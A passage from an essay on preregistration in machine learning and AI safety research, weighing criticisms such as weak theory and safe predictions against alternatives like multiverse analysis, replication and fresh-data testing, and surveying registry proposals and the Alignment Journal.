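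A researcher who pre-registers can also distort the record without lying. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining wounded soldiers with two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. A first look supports only the second, so he registers only that one. If he tests it on new soldiers, the test is valid, but nobody learns that the first hypothesis did badly. To prevent this, he would have to report the exploration too.

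*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect the measured safety of AI models, includes such a disclosure. Its plan is on the Open Science Framework, and an appendix explains that earlier exploratory tests, with 50 cases per condition, informed the registered hypotheses and therefore make the later results less novel as predictions.

### Safe hypotheses and the cost of error

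Socart also worries that researchers will register only predictions they expect to succeed. Epidemiologists raised the same concern in 2012, writing that prespecified hypotheses often "take little risk, invoke little imagination". The results so far do not fit this concern well, since registered reports in psychology support their hypotheses much less often than ordinary papers, and most of the main predictions about network internals described earlier failed. However, those researchers chose to register, and people who now avoid registration might well pick safer predictions if it became compulsory.

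He also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. A researcher can show that a technique helps in some setting by finding one, but would have to try every setting to show that it never helps. Zeny concedes that preregistration does not remove this asymmetry. But a plan can narrow the claim until both outcomes are informative. For example, it might state that the technique will raise accuracy by at least two points on three named datasets with a fixed tuning budget. A failure would count against that claim, though it would leave open whether the technique works elsewhere.

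Søgaard and colleagues think researchers should have to preregister only when a false positive could do serious harm. They mention legal and medical decision systems, and suggest that training very large language models might also qualify because it is expensive to repeat. Reviewers could reject a confirmatory paper in a high-risk area for lacking an approved plan, but authors could avoid this by labelling the work exploratory. They argue that in other areas, the field benefits from taking risks and often being wrong.

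Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 work. A lenient test that detects 80% of the good ideas and passes 5% of the bad ones gives 8 true positives and 4.5 false positives on average. A strict test that detects 60% and passes 1% gives 6 true positives and 0.9 false positives. The lenient test finds two more good ideas but also produces 3.6 more false positives, so it is the better choice if missing a good idea does more than 1.8 times as much harm as believing a bad one.

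This is a sound argument for lenient thresholds in low-risk work but a weaker one against preregistration, because a preregistered plan can set a lenient threshold. The plan prevents researchers from reporting a 5% false-positive rate for a test whose real rate is much higher, and readers need the real rate to make the calculation.

The proposal also relies on the field correcting its mistakes quickly. Herrmann and colleagues collect evidence that casts doubt on this. In one 2018 study, an older, standard type of language network outperformed more recent designs once researchers had tuned it properly. A 2019 review found that machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression, a much simpler method, in predicting clinical outcomes. Later work corrected these errors only after other researchers had built on the original claims.

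### Weak theory

Some psychologists and statisticians make a more basic criticism. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If a theory is so vague that many results would fit it, fixing one analysis in advance does not improve the theory. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

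Herrmann and colleagues describe a similar weakness in machine learning. Researchers usually want to conclude that one method is better than another in general, but they test both on a handful of datasets. Nobody has clearly defined which other datasets those are supposed to represent, so it is unclear how far the results generalize. Preregistering the datasets would stop a researcher from swapping them later, but it wouldn't establish what they represent.

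The criticism is correct. For example, a frozen test of either of the first two rival explanations of the permutation networks could have succeeded. But having to name a falsifying result can at least show, as Lakens and DeBruine argue, that a theory is not yet ready to test. Preregistration would be harmful here only if researchers or reviewers treated a completed form as a substitute for a good theory.

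### Alternatives that keep flexibility

One alternative is multiverse analysis, in which researchers list every reasonable option for each decision, run all the combinations and report the range of results. Mahale's thousands of circuits and Vaccaro's 2,430 anchoring experiments, described earlier, are examples. Researchers don't have to choose a single right analysis, and readers can see which decisions change the conclusion.

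But someone still has to decide which options are reasonable. Suppose a team compares a new method with an old one using four collections of datasets, three metrics, two ways of combining scores and five tuning budgets, which makes 120 analyses:

| Metric | Analyses | New method wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 40 | 38 |
| Ranking quality | 40 | 36 |
| Calibration (whether stated confidence matches accuracy) | 40 | 10 |
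| All three | 120 | 84 (70%) |

If the team decides after seeing the results that calibration is irrelevant, the new method wins 74 of 80 analyses, or 92.5%. That percentage is not the probability that the new method is better, because the analyses overlap and may all share the same confound. A multiverse analysis is most convincing if the team decides beforehand which analyses to include or lets a sceptic choose them. Vaccaro recommends combining it with pre-registration, using a plan that identifies which part of the multiverse is the confirmatory test.

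A second alternative is independent replication. Søgaard and colleagues think preregistration is less urgent in fields where replication is easy, and machine learning researchers have done a lot to make it easier. The 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility programme included a checklist for authors on matters such as how they ran their experiments and which statistics they reported. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), papers with more "yes" answers tended to be accepted more often, although this may only mean that careful authors write better papers.

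Rerunning the same code on the same data will reproduce a lucky result just as well as a real one. Herrmann and colleagues therefore distinguish between getting the same numbers again and reaching the same conclusion with new data or a new implementation, and say the field does too little of the latter. Replication also comes too late for anyone who has to act on the first paper, and some experiments, such as training a very large model, are too expensive for most other groups to repeat.

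The third alternative is to test claims on fresh data that arrive on a schedule. Researchers can explore freely between releases but must freeze their claims before each new batch. Suppose they have 120 exploratory findings, of which 20 are real. If the test on the new batch detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false-positive rate, 16 real findings and 5 false ones will pass on average. The share of real findings rises from 17% to 76%. Testing those findings on a second batch would leave about 13 real ones and probably no false ones.

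The proposal by Thomas and colleagues to wait for the next language model works in much the same way, with each release serving as a new batch. They warn that the plan must define eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies, which is difficult because companies keep adding and retiring model families. Fresh data also don't protect against a confound that recurs in every batch. Of the three alternatives, this one comes closest to serving the purpose of preregistration, mostly because it includes a freeze.

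### Proposals in AI safety research

AI safety researchers have considered building their own institutions for pre-registration. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a post that grew out of a training programme for new researchers, describes a public registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Researchers could see what others had already tried, and automated systems might one day combine thousands of small negative results, too many for a person to read.

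The post also gives reasons to doubt that a registry would work well. A failed experiment is almost no evidence against a technique if the researcher was incompetent, so someone would have to check the quality of each entry. The people best able to do this may have more valuable work. Companies would keep some research private. Some findings could be dangerous to publish, and a researcher who had registered the experiment might feel obliged to release them. Leaving such research out of the registry might not keep it hidden, because a novice could find it by looking for gaps. The post concludes that the registry is probably not a good idea and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead.

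Some of these drawbacks could be reduced. Registries already let authors keep a plan private for a time, which would help with dangerous topics, though other researchers could not use hidden plans to avoid repeating work. AI agents now make it easier to write up a failed experiment, but checking the result is still laborious, and Dong's went through 21 rounds of review. A registry would also show how many registered predictions were never published, which makes the case for one stronger than the post suggests.

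A single project can keep such a list for itself. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a catalogue that AI agents can add to but not edit. The agents check it for earlier attempts before starting a new one. The project treats its separate papers as one experiment with many tests. The paper's author had designed software to enforce the rules but had not put it into use.

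The Alignment Journal, which covers research on making AI systems act according to human values, has announced an advisory board and an editorial board. As of its latest announcement, from about September 2026, it was accepting papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal asks for negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalise an idea.

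The Alignment Journal also plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper, and to publish each article with a reviewer's summary of its strengths, weaknesses and caveats. This could give reviewers some of the time and credit they now lack for adversarial review. The journal has not announced plans to accept papers before their results exist, which is understandable because it concentrates on theory, and a proof has no outcome to conceal.

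The journal's focus on theory also limits its usefulness for preregistered work on network internals. Editors will reject without review any paper that reports findings about a model's internals but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will also reject tests of a model's abilities or tendencies without review, unless the paper also advances theory or concepts. A preregistered null result from a single probe on a single model would therefore probably need a different venue.
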